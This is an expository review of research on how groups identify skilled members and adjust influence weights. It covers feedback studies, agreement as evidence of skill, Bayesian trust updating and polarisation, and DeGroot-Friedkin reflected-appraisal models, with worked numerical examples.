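Without feedback, groups can be bad at recognising which members are skilled. In *An Input-Process-Output Analysis of Influence and Performance in Problem-Solving Groups*, Littlepage (1995) had students complete the Desert Survival Situation alone and in small groups. The correct answer in this exercise is not obvious even after somebody has proposed it. The groups tried to base their decisions on expertise but were not good at recognising it, and they relied on cues such as how much a person talked. Groups performed better when they had skilled members and recognised them.

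Results were more encouraging in a study of numerical estimates, *Using Relative Confidence Judgments to Evaluate Group Effectiveness (1995)*. Members could often identify the most accurate person, although nobody could prove that an estimate was right. Groups were at least as accurate as their best member nearly 40% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it seems, because a group can match its best member without knowing who that person is. If two equally skilled people make independent, normally distributed errors around the truth, their plain average is at least as accurate as the better of their two estimates on about 30% of questions, because their errors often have opposite signs and partly cancel out.

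Outcome feedback helps groups recognise their most accurate member but may not change their decisions. Henry, Strickland and colleagues (1996), in *Helping Groups Determine Their Most Accurate Member*, compared groups that practised numerical judgements with and without feedback. Groups with feedback were better at identifying their best member, even though the most accurate person usually changed from one item to the next. But they matched their best member's accuracy no more often than the other groups did. Henry and colleagues suggest that these groups learned which cues were valid but did not use them consistently.

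Their appraisals may therefore have improved without changing their influence weights. Alternatively, it may be sensible for a group to keep averaging. If a different member is the most accurate on each item, following the person with the best record is often a mistake.

Bonner (2000), in *Expertise in Group Problem-Solving*, argued that groups can recognise expertise only if the task has certain characteristics, including demonstrability and consistency. A task is demonstrable if someone with the right answer can show the others that it is right. Trivia and logic problems are usually demonstrable to some extent, but estimates of an unfamiliar quantity often are not until somebody reveals the true value.

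*When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (Coll, Bain and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments confirming that accurate feedback improves people's ability to identify expertise. But groups did worse when the researchers gave feedback and then put the worst performer in charge. Putting the worst performer in charge without feedback did not have this effect. In two further studies, people who knew that power and performance did not match thought the arrangement was less fair and expected less success. Feedback can therefore backfire if an organisation tells everyone who is best and then lets someone else decide.

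The benefits of a learned network also seem to depend on the people in it. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* describes an evacuation game in which groups changed their connections over several rounds. The researcher copied 40 of the networks that groups had developed by the fourth round and placed 567 inexperienced people in them, with the informant in the same position as before. In games with a disaster, these people did worse than the original groups had in their fourth round, and no better than the original groups had in their first. The copied networks were denser and had the informants near the centre, but this did not help people who had no history with one another and so had not learned that the informant was worth listening to.

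### How soon the weights settle, and on whom

People adjust quickly when everybody's scores are visible. After about five rounds, the participants who guessed correlations had gained most of the benefit of choosing their neighbours. In the first few rounds after the reshuffle, the centralisation index fell by only 0.046, which left the networks almost as unequal as before. Accuracy still improved again in rounds 16 to 20, so many participants must have switched from their old guides to new ones.

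Chat teams took longer, and their weights became nearly constant from the fourth report, after about 20 questions. Part of this stability comes from the chips, which cover all past questions, so the latest five made up a quarter of the record at the fourth report but only a ninth at the last.

Askarisichani and colleagues tested whether a member's past accuracy helped predict their later influence beyond what past influence predicted. It did for about 70% of members when the test included the previous one or two reports. Accuracy affected a member's self-weight soonest, and influence over others tended to follow. But these results are weak evidence about timing, because each person had only nine reports. Both accuracy and influence were also cumulative, and two smooth trends can easily look like cause and effect in such tests.

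A team that decides whom to rely on after 20 questions may choose the wrong person. If the example team's accuracy figures were the members' true skills and their answers were independent, the second-best member would have about a one-in-five chance of outscoring the best member over those 20 questions.

Some of the 74% of teams that agreed on a single most influential member may have made this mistake, since the figure measures only whether members agreed, not whether they chose correctly. Members may also stop checking their choice once they agree, so a mistaken choice can last even though they keep seeing the correct answers.

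## Judging peers when the truth is never revealed

Many groups never find out whether they were right. An admissions committee does not learn how the applicants it rejected would have done, and a panel of appeal judges has no list of correct answers. Members of such groups can still compare their colleagues' judgements with their own. People who are usually right tend to agree with each other, so agreement is evidence of skill, though often weak evidence.

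### Agreement as evidence

Suppose a judge answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability q and a peer does so with probability p. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Each extra percentage point of accuracy in the peer adds only 2q − 1 points to this rate, or 0.2 points for a judge who is right 60% of the time. The table shows how often different judges agree with two peers, one who is right 80% of the time and one who is right 60% of the time. The last column gives the number of questions, by a normal approximation, that a judge needs for a 95% chance of ranking the two peers correctly.

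| Judge's accuracy | Agreement with the 80% peer | Agreement with the 60% peer | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (same as outcome feedback) | 80% | 60% | 27 |
| 90% | 74% | 58% | 44 |
| 70% | 62% | 54% | 180 |
| 60% | 56% | 52% | 740 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |
| 40% | 44% | 48% | the better peer looks worse |

A judge who is right 60% of the time therefore needs about 27 times as many questions to tell which of two peers is better as someone who sees the correct answers. On a committee that decides one question a week, this would take 14 years. The less accurate members, who would gain most from following a skilled colleague, are the least able to identify one. A judge who is usually wrong, perhaps because the questions mislead most people, will even prefer the worse peer.

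Judges who treat the agreement rate as the peer's accuracy also underestimate good peers. If a judge is right 60% of the time, even a perfect peer will agree with them only 60% of the time. Judges who know their own accuracy, q, can correct for this by solving the formula for the peer's accuracy, p, but this requires dividing by 2q − 1. When q is 0.6, that multiplies any chance error in the observed agreement rate by five.

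Three members can estimate their accuracies from how often they agree, even if none of them knows their own accuracy beforehand. Suppose that on questions with two possible answers, Ann agrees with Bob 62% of the time and with Carol 56%, while Bob and Carol agree 54% of the time. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. If errors are independent, each of these numbers is the product of the two members' values of 2p − 1, where p is a member's accuracy. Ann's value squared is 0.24 × 0.12 ÷ 0.08 = 0.36, so her value is 0.6 and her accuracy is 80%. The same calculation gives 70% for Bob and 60% for Carol. Accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates, so the three also have to assume that they are usually right.

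### Using one's own confidence

People feel surer of some answers than of others, which can help them judge their peers. Suppose Ann is right 90% of the time on the half of the questions she feels sure about, and only guesses on the rest. She learns nothing about a peer from whether they agree with her guesses. If she counts every question, she is right 70% of the time and needs about 180 questions to rank the two peers in the table. If she counts only the questions she feels sure about, she needs 44 of them, or about 88 questions in all.

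Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people without outcome feedback use their confidence in their own answers to judge whether a peer is right, in roughly the following way. If a judge is 80% sure of an answer and a peer disagrees, the judge gives the peer a 20% chance of being right. If the judge is only guessing, agreement and disagreement count the same.

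In their first experiment, 46 people saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. Participants rated their confidence, heard advice from one of four computer-controlled advisers and then gave a final answer. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers.

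Participants without feedback moved further towards the more accurate advisers, and did not differ significantly from the feedback group in their behaviour. They also tended to say they trusted the more accurate advisers more, but this effect fell just short of statistical significance. With only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of feedback. It does show that people can learn something about an adviser's skill without seeing a correct answer, at least when the adviser's errors are unrelated to their own.

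### Shared errors

Colleagues' errors are often correlated, which makes agreement a misleading sign of skill. If a judge is right on 70% of questions, a peer who is always right agrees with the judge on only 70% of them. A peer who makes all of the judge's mistakes and some others may be right on only 60% of questions, yet agree with the judge on 90%.

Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment separated accuracy from agreement. Another 46 people did the dot task with four advisers, one for each combination of high or low accuracy and high or low agreement, so two advisers were high on one and low on the other. The last two columns follow from the design and show what a participant could have learned from each adviser.

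| Adviser | Adviser is right | Adviser agrees | Participant is right when they agree | Participant is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but often disagrees | 80% | 60% | 92% | 38% |
| Inaccurate but often agrees | 60% | 80% | 69% | 75% |

Participants had good reason to switch answers when the accurate adviser disagreed with them. They should have become slightly less confident when the inaccurate adviser agreed with them, since they were right more often when that adviser disagreed.

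Without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on how often an adviser agreed with them, not on how often the adviser was right. The adviser's accuracy still had a small effect on how far participants moved their answers toward the adviser's, which fits the idea that they gave more weight to agreement when they felt sure. With feedback, accuracy affected trust more than agreement did. But participants still gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often, even though the feedback showed that others were equally accurate.

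A third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, tested the role of confidence more directly. All three advisers were right 70% of the time and agreed with the participant equally often overall. One agreed more when the participant was right and confident, as a person with the same biases would. Another agreed more when the participant was right but unsure, which is more useful because that is when people need support. Participants who received feedback trusted the more useful adviser more than the one who seemed to share their biases. Those without feedback rated the latter highest, though the lead over the more useful adviser was not statistically significant.

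Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated what such habits do to a larger group. After each question, an agent revised its trust in a partner by the rule

new trust = old trust + 0.1 × (partner's score − old trust)

Agents scored a partner on accuracy when they received feedback, and otherwise estimated that score from how much the partner agreed with them. Half of the agents leaned towards one answer before seeing any evidence and half towards the other, and both camps were equally accurate on average. Agents who always received feedback came to trust both camps equally. The less often agents received feedback, the more they favoured their own camp, especially when the evidence was weak and their answers depended more on their prior leanings.

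In a small group, this habit would reduce the influence of people whose errors differ from everyone else's, although they may deserve more influence than their accuracy alone suggests.

### How a small bias becomes a large one

Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, work out how far shared bias can distort trust. In their model, people follow the news on one question after another and never learn the truth. They judge a news source by comparing its reports with their own reasoning, which they believe to be unbiased.

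Let a be the correlation between a person's reasoning and the truth, and b its correlation with a political position that has nothing to do with the truth. The source's reports have corresponding correlations α and β. Over many questions, the correlation between the source's reports and the person's reasoning approaches aα + bβ. The person knows a but assumes that b is zero, so they divide by a to estimate the source's accuracy:

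trust = α + bβ/a

The second term is the error. When a person's own reasoning is weak, a is small, so even a small bias b can have a large effect. Suppose a is 0.2 and b is 0.1. A neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 correctly gets a trust of 0.6. A source with an accuracy of only 0.4 and a bias of 0.6 in the same direction as the person's gets a trust of 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the person prefers it to the more accurate neutral source. Someone with an equal bias in the other direction gives the same source a trust of 0.1.

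The error disappears if the sources are unbiased, since β is then zero. Biased people can therefore learn whom to trust as long as nobody they listen to is biased in a related way. Seeing all the sources instead of choosing one is a less reliable remedy, since Gentzkow and colleagues show that it can reduce disagreement, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People who are unsure of their own accuracy may also become overconfident, because when a source agrees with them more closely than they expected, they conclude that their own reasoning is better than it is.

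People need some fixed standard for judging sources, so they cannot simply stop assuming that they are unbiased. Gentzkow and colleagues show that someone with no trusted standard could never rule out that a source is always wrong, just as Ann, Bob and Carol could not rule out that all three of them are usually wrong. The model concerns political news, but the same calculation applies to committee members who trained in the same place and take their shared assumptions for common sense.

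### Updating belief and trust together

So far the judge has used a series of questions to learn about a peer. People also revise their trust while still discussing a single question. If a stranger insists that the Earth is flat, most listeners conclude that the stranger is unreliable.

In *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, Olsson (2013) describes a computer model called Laputa that works this way. Members discuss whether a claim is true. Each has a belief, which is the probability they give the claim, and a level of trust in each source, which is the probability they give to its next message being right. If a member has belief c and trust r, a message in favour of the claim changes the belief to

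rc ÷ (rc + (1 − r)(1 − c))

The member does not know the source's true reliability, so they keep a probability for every possible value x. They multiply each of these probabilities by

xc + (1 − x)(1 − c)

and rescale them to add up to 1. This is the agreement formula again, with the member's current belief in place of a judge's accuracy. Trust therefore rises when a source says what the member already thinks likely.

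Suppose a member's belief is 0.70 and their trust in a source is 0.67, with higher reliabilities proportionally more likely. A message in favour raises belief to 0.82 and trust to 0.71. A message against lowers belief to 0.54 and trust to 0.62. Once trust falls below one half, the member expects the source to be wrong, so a message against the member's view strengthens that view. With a trust of 0.4, for example, such a message raises belief from 0.70 to 0.78.

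The order of the messages also matters. If the member hears one message in favour and then one against from the same source, belief ends at 0.66, but in the opposite order it ends at 0.65. A full Bayesian calculation gives 0.70 either way, since a source that contradicts itself once has provided no evidence about the claim. The model's results differ because it stores belief and trust separately. After a favourable message, the claim is more likely to be true if the source is reliable, and a full calculation would preserve that link. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) describes Olsson's agents as naive Bayesians for reasons like this.

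Revising trust in this way makes sense for an individual who already knows something about the question from other sources. In *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018) simulated single agents who received ten pieces of evidence from a source of unknown reliability. Agents who revised their trust did about as well as agents who never changed it, and slightly worse when the source was clearly better than chance. But when their starting beliefs matched how often such claims were true, agents who revised their trust did better. In *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, Merdes (2018) likewise describes the strategy as failing in unfavourable conditions but helping people whose background knowledge is accurate enough.

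Group members' beliefs soon stop being independent checks on one another. If Ann persuades Bob and he later repeats her view, his message seems to confirm her belief, even though it contains little that she did not tell him. She therefore becomes more confident and trusts him more. In Olsson's simulations, members who started on the same side became more extreme and increasingly trusted one another.

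Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents and compared agents who revised their trust with agents who kept it fixed. The agents judged a claim that was always true, using messages from each other and outside evidence of varying reliability. Agents who revised their trust approached the truth faster at first, but those with fixed trust overtook them when the outside evidence was right only 66% of the time. Some networks of agents who revised their trust split into two lasting camps, whose members could distrust the other camp and treat its messages as support for their own view. Isolated agents with fixed trust learned slowly, but they would eventually reach the truth if their evidence was better than chance.

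Olsson concludes that even ideally rational people can polarise. Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel objected in 2018 that Laputa's agents are not fully rational, because they ignore some information about the quality of their evidence (higher-order information). *Why Bayesian agents polarize* replies that adding such information in the way they proposed does not prevent polarisation. It attributes polarisation to agents judging sources by their own expectations and allowing that a source may be systematically wrong.

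Whether this counts as rational depends on what members know about one another's sources. Laputa's agents treat simultaneous messages as independent. That assumption is reasonable for someone consulting strangers, but false when members have been talking to each other. Each step may be sensible given the assumption, but the group then counts the same evidence several times. Angere and Olsson (2016) found that more connections made Laputa's groups perform worse, but could improve performance if members shared only what they were nearly certain of and did not repeat a view without new evidence.

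### Well informed or well understood

Influence can fail to follow skill even when everyone knows who is skilled. Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, give the example of a committee choosing a reviewer for a promotion case. A young specialist may know the field best, but the committee cannot tell whether their "excellent" is high praise or routine. A senior generalist knows less, but the committee has read many of their reviews and can interpret them.

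In the model, members face a new unknown quantity in each period. Member j starts from a personal expectation, called a *perspective*, which stays the same across periods and which others can only estimate. The member then receives private information with precision π_j, the inverse of its error variance. This precision measures the member's expertise, which varies from period to period and which everyone can see. The member's opinion is a weighted average of their perspective, with weight 1/(1 + π_j), and their information, with weight π_j/(1 + π_j).

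Each member may consult one other person per period. Somebody who knows j's perspective can subtract its effect and recover the information behind the opinion. If member i knows it only with precision v_ij, the error variance of what i learns is

1/π_j + 1/(π_j² × v_ij)

The first term is small if j is well informed, and the second is small if i understands j well. Members consult whoever has the lowest total of the two. Suppose expertise ranges from 1 to 2 and members start with a precision of 0.3 about everyone's perspective. A stranger with an expertise of 2 has a total of 0.5 + 0.83 = 1.33. Now suppose a familiar colleague has an expertise of 1, and i knows their perspective with a precision of 5. The colleague's total is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so i consults the colleague, who is half as well informed as the stranger.

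Each consultation makes the colleague easier to understand, so early choices reinforce themselves. Once v_ij exceeds 3 in this example, i prefers the colleague even when the colleague is at their worst and the stranger is at their best, so i never consults the stranger again. Every consultation adds at least 0.25 to v_ij, so v_ij passes 3 after at most 11 consultations.

Two members who begin with the same colleague may still go separate ways. The gain in precision from a consultation is

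(1 + π_i) ÷ (π_j × (1 + π_i + π_j))

A member with an expertise of 2 who consults a colleague with an expertise of 1 gains 0.75, because the colleague's perspective makes up half of the colleague's opinion and the member has a good idea of what information the colleague received. When the less expert member consults the more expert one, the gain is only 0.25, because perspective makes up a third of the opinion and the less expert member knows less about the information behind it. The more expert member may therefore become attached to the less expert one, who moves on to someone better informed.

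The long-run result depends on how well members understand one another at the start. In this example, if the initial precision of that understanding is above 0.5, everyone eventually consults whoever is best informed. If it is below about 0.07, everyone keeps consulting the first person they consulted. In between, early chance events determine who listens to whom, and for some values the group can split into subgroups that never consult each other.

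Sethi and Yildiz simulated the case with an initial precision of 0.3, giving each member an expertise of 1 or 2 with equal probability. In groups of three, 82% of members kept consulting both colleagues, but in groups of seven, fewer than 2% kept consulting all six. With seven to fifteen members, about nine in ten settled on three to five colleagues and ignored the rest, even when one of them was better informed.

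The same mechanism favours people from one's own field. An editor understands a specialist in the editor's own field faster, because the editor is better informed about the papers they both judge. The editor may then keep asking this specialist about papers from another field, although an expert in that field would know more.

Learning the truth afterward would not necessarily solve this problem. In a version of the model where decision-makers consult a separate pool of experts and learn the truth after each period, they all come to rely on the same experts. If the pool is large and the decision-makers understand the experts poorly at first, they are likely to settle on a tiny fraction of them. Better-informed experts may be left out, because learning the truth gives the decision-makers no experience with people they never consult.

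## How past influence changes the weight members give themselves

Members can also change how much they listen to others overall, even if no one knows who was right in earlier discussions. A committee member who has won the last three arguments may be harder to persuade in the fourth, while a colleague whom everyone ignored may start to give way.

In *reflected appraisal*, members adjust the weight they give themselves according to the influence they had in earlier discussions. The idea that people come to see themselves as others see them goes back to the sociologist Charles Horton Cooley in 1902, and Friedkin applied it to influence networks in 2011. According to Friedkin and colleagues, members who succeed in influencing a group become more assertive and less willing to change their minds, while those who fail become quieter, less certain and more accommodating.

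### The DeGroot-Friedkin model

Jia and colleagues turned reflected appraisal into an exact rule. They split each member's influence weights into a self-weight x_i, which changes from one issue to the next, and relative weights C_ij, which stay fixed. The relative weights describe how member i divides their attention among colleagues, so they add up to 1 for each member and C_ii is 0. The influence weights are then

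w_ii = x_i and w_ij = (1 − x_i) × C_ij

On each issue, the group follows DeGroot's rule until everyone agrees. Each member's self-weight on the next issue equals their social power on this one.

Social power must satisfy the equation from the first section, p_j = p_1·w_1j + … + p_n·w_nj. Moving the term for member j's own weight to the left gives

(1 − x_j)·p_j = sum over the other members i of (1 − x_i)·p_i·C_ij

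The quantities (1 − x_i)·p_i therefore stay the same when they are multiplied by C, so they are proportional to its left eigenvector, c. It follows that

p_i is proportional to c_i/(1 − x_i)

c_i is the power member i would have if nobody gave weight to their own opinion. It depends only on how members divide their attention among the other members. A high self-weight raises a member's power above c_i because the member holds on to their opinion while others move towards it.

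The process stops when self-weights and power are equal, which means that x_i is proportional to c_i/(1 − x_i). Suppose three members have these relative weights:

| | To member 1 | To member 2 | To member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 gives | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Member 2 gives | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Member 3 gives | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 |

For this network, c is (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). If everyone starts with a self-weight of one third, these values are the members' powers on the first issue and so their self-weights on the second. Dividing each c_i by 1 − x_i then gives 0.67, 0.54 and 0.33. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives the powers on the second issue, 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22. After more issues, the powers settle near 0.48, 0.32 and 0.19.

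Member 1 starts with 1.6 times as much power as member 3 and ends with 2.5 times as much. Member 2 starts above the average of one third but loses a little power. *On the Dynamics of Influence and Appraisal Networks* (Bullo, 2018) describes the equilibrium as an "extreme version" of c, with the members in the same order but further apart in power.

These equations don't include the members' accuracy, so the same change in power can help one group and harm another. Suppose the members' errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 for member 3 and 2 for the others. As power shifts from its initial values to equilibrium, the standard deviation of the group's error rises from 1.09 to 1.18. Equal weights would give 1.00, and the best weights would give 0.82. If member 1 is the accurate one instead, the same shift lowers the standard deviation of the group's error from 0.95 to 0.89.

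### Early confidence fades

Members' initial self-weights don't affect the equilibrium. Suppose member 3 in the group above starts with a self-weight of 0.8, while the others start at 0.1. Member 3 has a power of 0.60 on the first issue, then 0.40, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.21 on the next four. The others give member 3's opinion too little weight to sustain such a high self-weight, so member 3's power after each discussion is lower than their self-weight before it.

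*Evolution of Social Power in Social Networks with Dynamic Topology* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2017) proves that the effect of members' initial self-weights fades exponentially fast, even if the relative weights change from issue to issue. The proof requires that every member can influence every other, directly or indirectly. The exception is a member who starts with a self-weight of exactly 1. This person gives no weight to others' opinions, so the group adopts theirs and their self-weight stays at 1.

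Groups have good reason to change the relative weights members give one another from one issue to the next. In *On the Analysis of the DeGroot-Friedkin Model with Dynamic Relative Interaction Matrices* (2017), Ye, Liu and colleagues give the example of a government cabinet that regularly discusses defence, finance and social security. Ministers should listen to different colleagues on each subject. If the subjects alternate regularly, the model has a solution in which members' power rises and falls in a matching cycle.

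Reflected appraisal carries self-weights from one subject into the next, which can cancel the benefit of listening to specialists. Suppose a group alternates between finance and defence, and its three members have centralities c of (0.40, 0.35, 0.25) on finance and (0.25, 0.35, 0.40) on defence. Member 1 is then the finance specialist and member 3 the defence specialist. In the long run, member 2 has the most power on both subjects, with 0.37 against 0.36 for the relevant specialist. Each specialist starts their own subject with a low self-weight because they had little influence on the previous one.

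Members' power becomes equal if the relative weights that each member receives from colleagues add up to 1, as they do when everyone divides their attention equally. Every c_i is then 1/n, and so is every member's final power. Ye and colleagues show that this remains true when the network keeps changing, as long as the weights each member receives add up to 1 in every new network.

### When one member ends up with all the power

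In a *star network*, one member at the centre listens to the others, and each of them listens only to the centre. The central member's c_i is exactly one half, so the process has no equilibrium with all self-weights below 1. The central member's power approaches 1 whatever their skill.

Power concentrates slowly in the central member of a star network. In a three-person star where the central member divides their attention equally between the other two and everyone starts with a self-weight of one third, the central member's power is 0.50 on the first issue, 0.60 on the second and 0.67 on the third, but only 0.89 on the fifteenth.

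In Friedkin and colleagues' 2016 version of the model, one member usually comes to dominate the group even when the network isn't a star. This version replaces DeGroot's rule with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which a member's self-weight also determines how firmly they hold to their first opinion. The table compares the two versions for the network above, starting from equal self-weights.

| Issue | Members' power, DeGroot's rule | Members' power, Friedkin-Johnsen model |
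|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.38, 0.34, 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.43, 0.35, 0.22 | 0.43, 0.35, 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.45, 0.34, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.20 | 0.66, 0.28, 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.48, 0.33, 0.19 | 0.88, 0.11, 0.01 |

Under DeGroot's rule, a member with a self-weight of 0 still has some power because colleagues hear their first opinion before it changes. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, however, this early influence fades as other members keep returning to their own first opinions. The member ends up with no power, and so has a self-weight of 0 on the next issue too.

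In simulations by Friedkin and colleagues, one member still came to dominate the group when the weights members gave each colleague changed at random. When who listened to whom also changed at random, the group still moved towards having one dominant member, but large disruptions could change who that was. There are rare exceptions to this pattern, including a group in which everyone gives all colleagues equal relative weights.

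### Influence over fifteen issues

To test whether people adjust their self-weights in this way, Friedkin and colleagues randomly assigned undergraduates to the 30 groups of four. The 15 risky choices came in random order, and groups faced either high or low pressure to reach a consensus. On each issue, members privately recorded an opinion, discussed the question face to face and recorded a final opinion. They then reported influence weights by dividing 100 units, as in the trivia experiment, but only for the issue they had just discussed.

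The researchers calculated each member's power from the reported weights. They first checked the underlying model of discussion, which predicted final opinions from first opinions and these weights without any fitting. The predictions correlated at 0.87 with the actual final opinions and at 0.81 with the changes of opinion.

Members who had more power on earlier issues gave themselves more weight on the next one. Self-weight was more strongly linked to a member's average power over all earlier issues than to their power on the previous issue alone, and the link with average power grew stronger over the series. In the researchers' regression, a member whose average power was 0.1 higher had a self-weight about 0.05 higher after the first issue and about 0.17 higher after the fourteenth. Past power also predicted future power, more strongly towards the end of the series.

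A stable trait could produce part of this pattern. If some people are stubborn on every issue, they will have high self-weights and high power throughout, and an average over many issues will measure their stubbornness better than an average over one or two. The researchers observed differences in influence but didn't create them, so a stronger test would be to randomly give some members more influence and then check whether their self-weights rise.

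The exact rule also gets the size of the self-weights wrong. If self-weights equalled power, they would average 0.25 in a group of four. In the experiment they averaged about 0.64, so members relied on themselves much more than the model predicts from their past influence. The results support the direction of the adjustment, but the equation is only a rough guide to its size.

Influence became less widespread within the groups over the series. Counting each pair of members in both directions, the share with at least some reported influence fell from about 84% at first to about 67% by the eleventh issue. More members reported that nobody had influenced them, and discussions shortened from about 15 minutes to 11. Friedkin and colleagues interpret these changes as movement towards a network in which one confident member leads and the others accommodate that member.

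The groups did not become more likely to agree, however. Across all 450 discussions, 37% ended in disagreement, 32% in consensus on one member's first opinion and 31% in a compromise. On average, members' power levelled off at unequal values, but no single member came to hold all of it.

Friedkin and colleagues expect reflected appraisal mainly in groups that want to reach a consensus. There, giving way helps the group, and holding out without support looks antisocial. Members who have no need to agree have less reason to respond to their past influence.

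### When the true answer wins

In *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences*, Friedkin and Bullo (2017) turned from choices about risk to problems with correct answers. Earlier experiments had produced mixed findings on when groups adopt or abandon the truth.

In Bullo's example of such a problem, two medical teams work independently on a cure, and the task is to find the chance that at least one succeeds. Team A must solve two problems, with success probabilities of 0.60 and 0.45, and team B must solve three, with success probabilities of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95. If all the problems are independent, team A succeeds with a probability of 0.27 and team B with a probability of 0.646, so the chance of a cure is 1 − 0.73 × 0.354, or about 74%.

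Suppose one member correctly calculates 74% and the other three guess 50%. If all four have equal power, the average of the group's final answers is 56%. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, everyone adopts 74% if the correct member is the only one who keeps some attachment to their first answer. If the only one is instead a member who guessed 50%, everyone adopts 50%, because the model treats true and false answers the same way.

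Friedkin and Bullo conclude that this model substantially clarifies how a true position prevails in a group. In *The Dynamics of Opinion*, a report from their university, Medina (2017) says their work analyzes when a group's influence system spreads a true position and when it spreads a false one.

According to Bullo's summary, both learning and reflected appraisal also took place over the series of problems. The two can work together when a correct answer is easy to demonstrate. A member who shows colleagues the calculation gains influence because they are right, so the higher self-weight they bring to the next problem is at least partly deserved. But reflected appraisal would raise their self-weight just as much if they had gained that influence by talking the most.

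### Choosing a self-weight for accuracy

Self-weights can also bring a group to the best possible estimate if each member instead chooses the self-weight that minimises the variance of their own final estimate. *Wisdom of Crowds Through Myopic Self-Confidence Adaptation* (Como, Fagnani and Proskurnikov, 2025) models this choice, keeping the fixed relative weights and DeGroot's rule. It assumes that members' first estimates are unbiased and that their errors are uncorrelated.

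If no self-weight equals 1, all members end up with the same estimate. They therefore have the same error, and anyone who reduces their own error also reduces everyone else's. The best shares of power are again proportional to 1/σ_i². Since power is proportional to c_i/(1 − x_i), the best self-weights satisfy

1 − x_i = k × c_i × σ_i²

for some positive number k small enough to keep every self-weight at or above 0. Skilled members should have high self-weights, especially if their colleagues pay them little attention. Members whom colleagues listen to more than their skill deserves should have low ones.

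In the earlier group, where member 3 has a standard deviation of 1 and the others 2, one solution is self-weights of 0, 0.125 and 0.84. These give powers of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which are the best shares. Reflected appraisal would leave member 3 with a power of only 0.19. The relative weights are the same in both cases, and the other members still give member 3 too little attention, but in the first case member 3's high self-weight makes up for this.

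Any smaller k gives the same powers with higher self-weights. For example, self-weights of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.92 leave the powers unchanged, but the group takes longer to agree.

Como and colleagues analyse the members' choices as a game. In a *Nash equilibrium*, no member can improve their own result by changing only their own choice. The equilibrium is strict if any such change would make that member's result worse. Como and colleagues prove that the strict equilibria are exactly the choices that minimise the group's error. If no two members are equally accurate, there are no other equilibria.

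When some members are equally accurate, a group can get stuck with larger errors than necessary. Suppose two experts have a standard deviation of 1, a third member has 2, and both experts have a self-weight of 1. If only one expert starts to listen, that expert gains nothing, because everyone eventually adopts the other expert's estimate, which is no more accurate. Both experts therefore keep an error of 1.00, although all three members could reach 0.67 by cooperating. If the third member listens equally to both experts, this member's error falls to 0.71, lower than either expert's.

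Como and colleagues also show how a group can escape. At each step, a randomly chosen member switches to a self-weight that is best given everyone else's, choosing at random among ties. From any starting point, the group eventually reaches the strict equilibria. Breaking ties at random matters because a stubborn expert who gains nothing by listening must sometimes start listening anyway. Real experts may keep their old habits instead.

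Members can make most of the improvement quickly. If everyone in the earlier group starts with a self-weight of 0, the standard deviation of the group's error is 1.09. Member 3's best response is a self-weight of 0.83, which raises their power from 0.25 to 0.67 and lowers the standard deviation to 0.82, almost exactly the minimum.

But to calculate this response, member 3 needs to know everybody's error variance and position in the network, and the others' self-weights. A member could instead try different self-weights and compare their own final errors, but this would require outcome feedback on many questions. The result shows that self-weights are enough to correct a poor network when members know one another's skill, but not how members learn this.

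People can change their own estimates less when those estimates are likely to be good, as the participants who estimated correlations did. This is simpler than calculating the best weights.

### Knowing one's own power

Reflected appraisal also requires knowledge that members may lack. A member can calculate their power exactly only if they know the whole influence network and how attached everyone is to their first opinion. Tian, Fontan and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks*, show how members could learn their power from the people who listen to them.

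Let q_i be member i's estimate of their own power, and let s_i be their susceptibility, the number that is 0 for someone who never changes their opinion. Members repeatedly revise their estimates by the rule

new q_i = (1 − s_i) × [sum over members j of w_ji × q_j × s_j/(1 − s_j)] + (1 − s_i)/n

The last term is the power member i has just by holding on to their first opinion. The sum adds member i's influence through others and the weight member i keeps on their own current opinion. Influence over powerful people counts for more, as does influence over people less stubborn than member i. A member needs to know how much weight each listener gives them, how stubborn the listener is and how much power the listener believes they have.

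In the first section's example with susceptibilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2, the true powers are 0.35, 0.29 and 0.35. If every member starts out believing that their power is 1, their estimates are 0.39, 0.33 and 0.39 after five revisions and within 0.003 of the true powers after ten. Tian and colleagues prove that the estimates converge exponentially fast from any starting values, as long as everyone has some attachment to their first opinion and at least one person is open to influence. A simpler rule that leaves out the comparison of stubbornness does not lead to the true powers.

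In an extension of the model, members use these estimates of their power as their self-weights while the estimates are still changing. Under additional conditions on the network and on members' stubbornness, the estimates converge to the same equilibrium as when members know their true power. Stubbornness is fixed in this model, whereas in the 2016 version a member who loses power becomes less attached to their first opinion.

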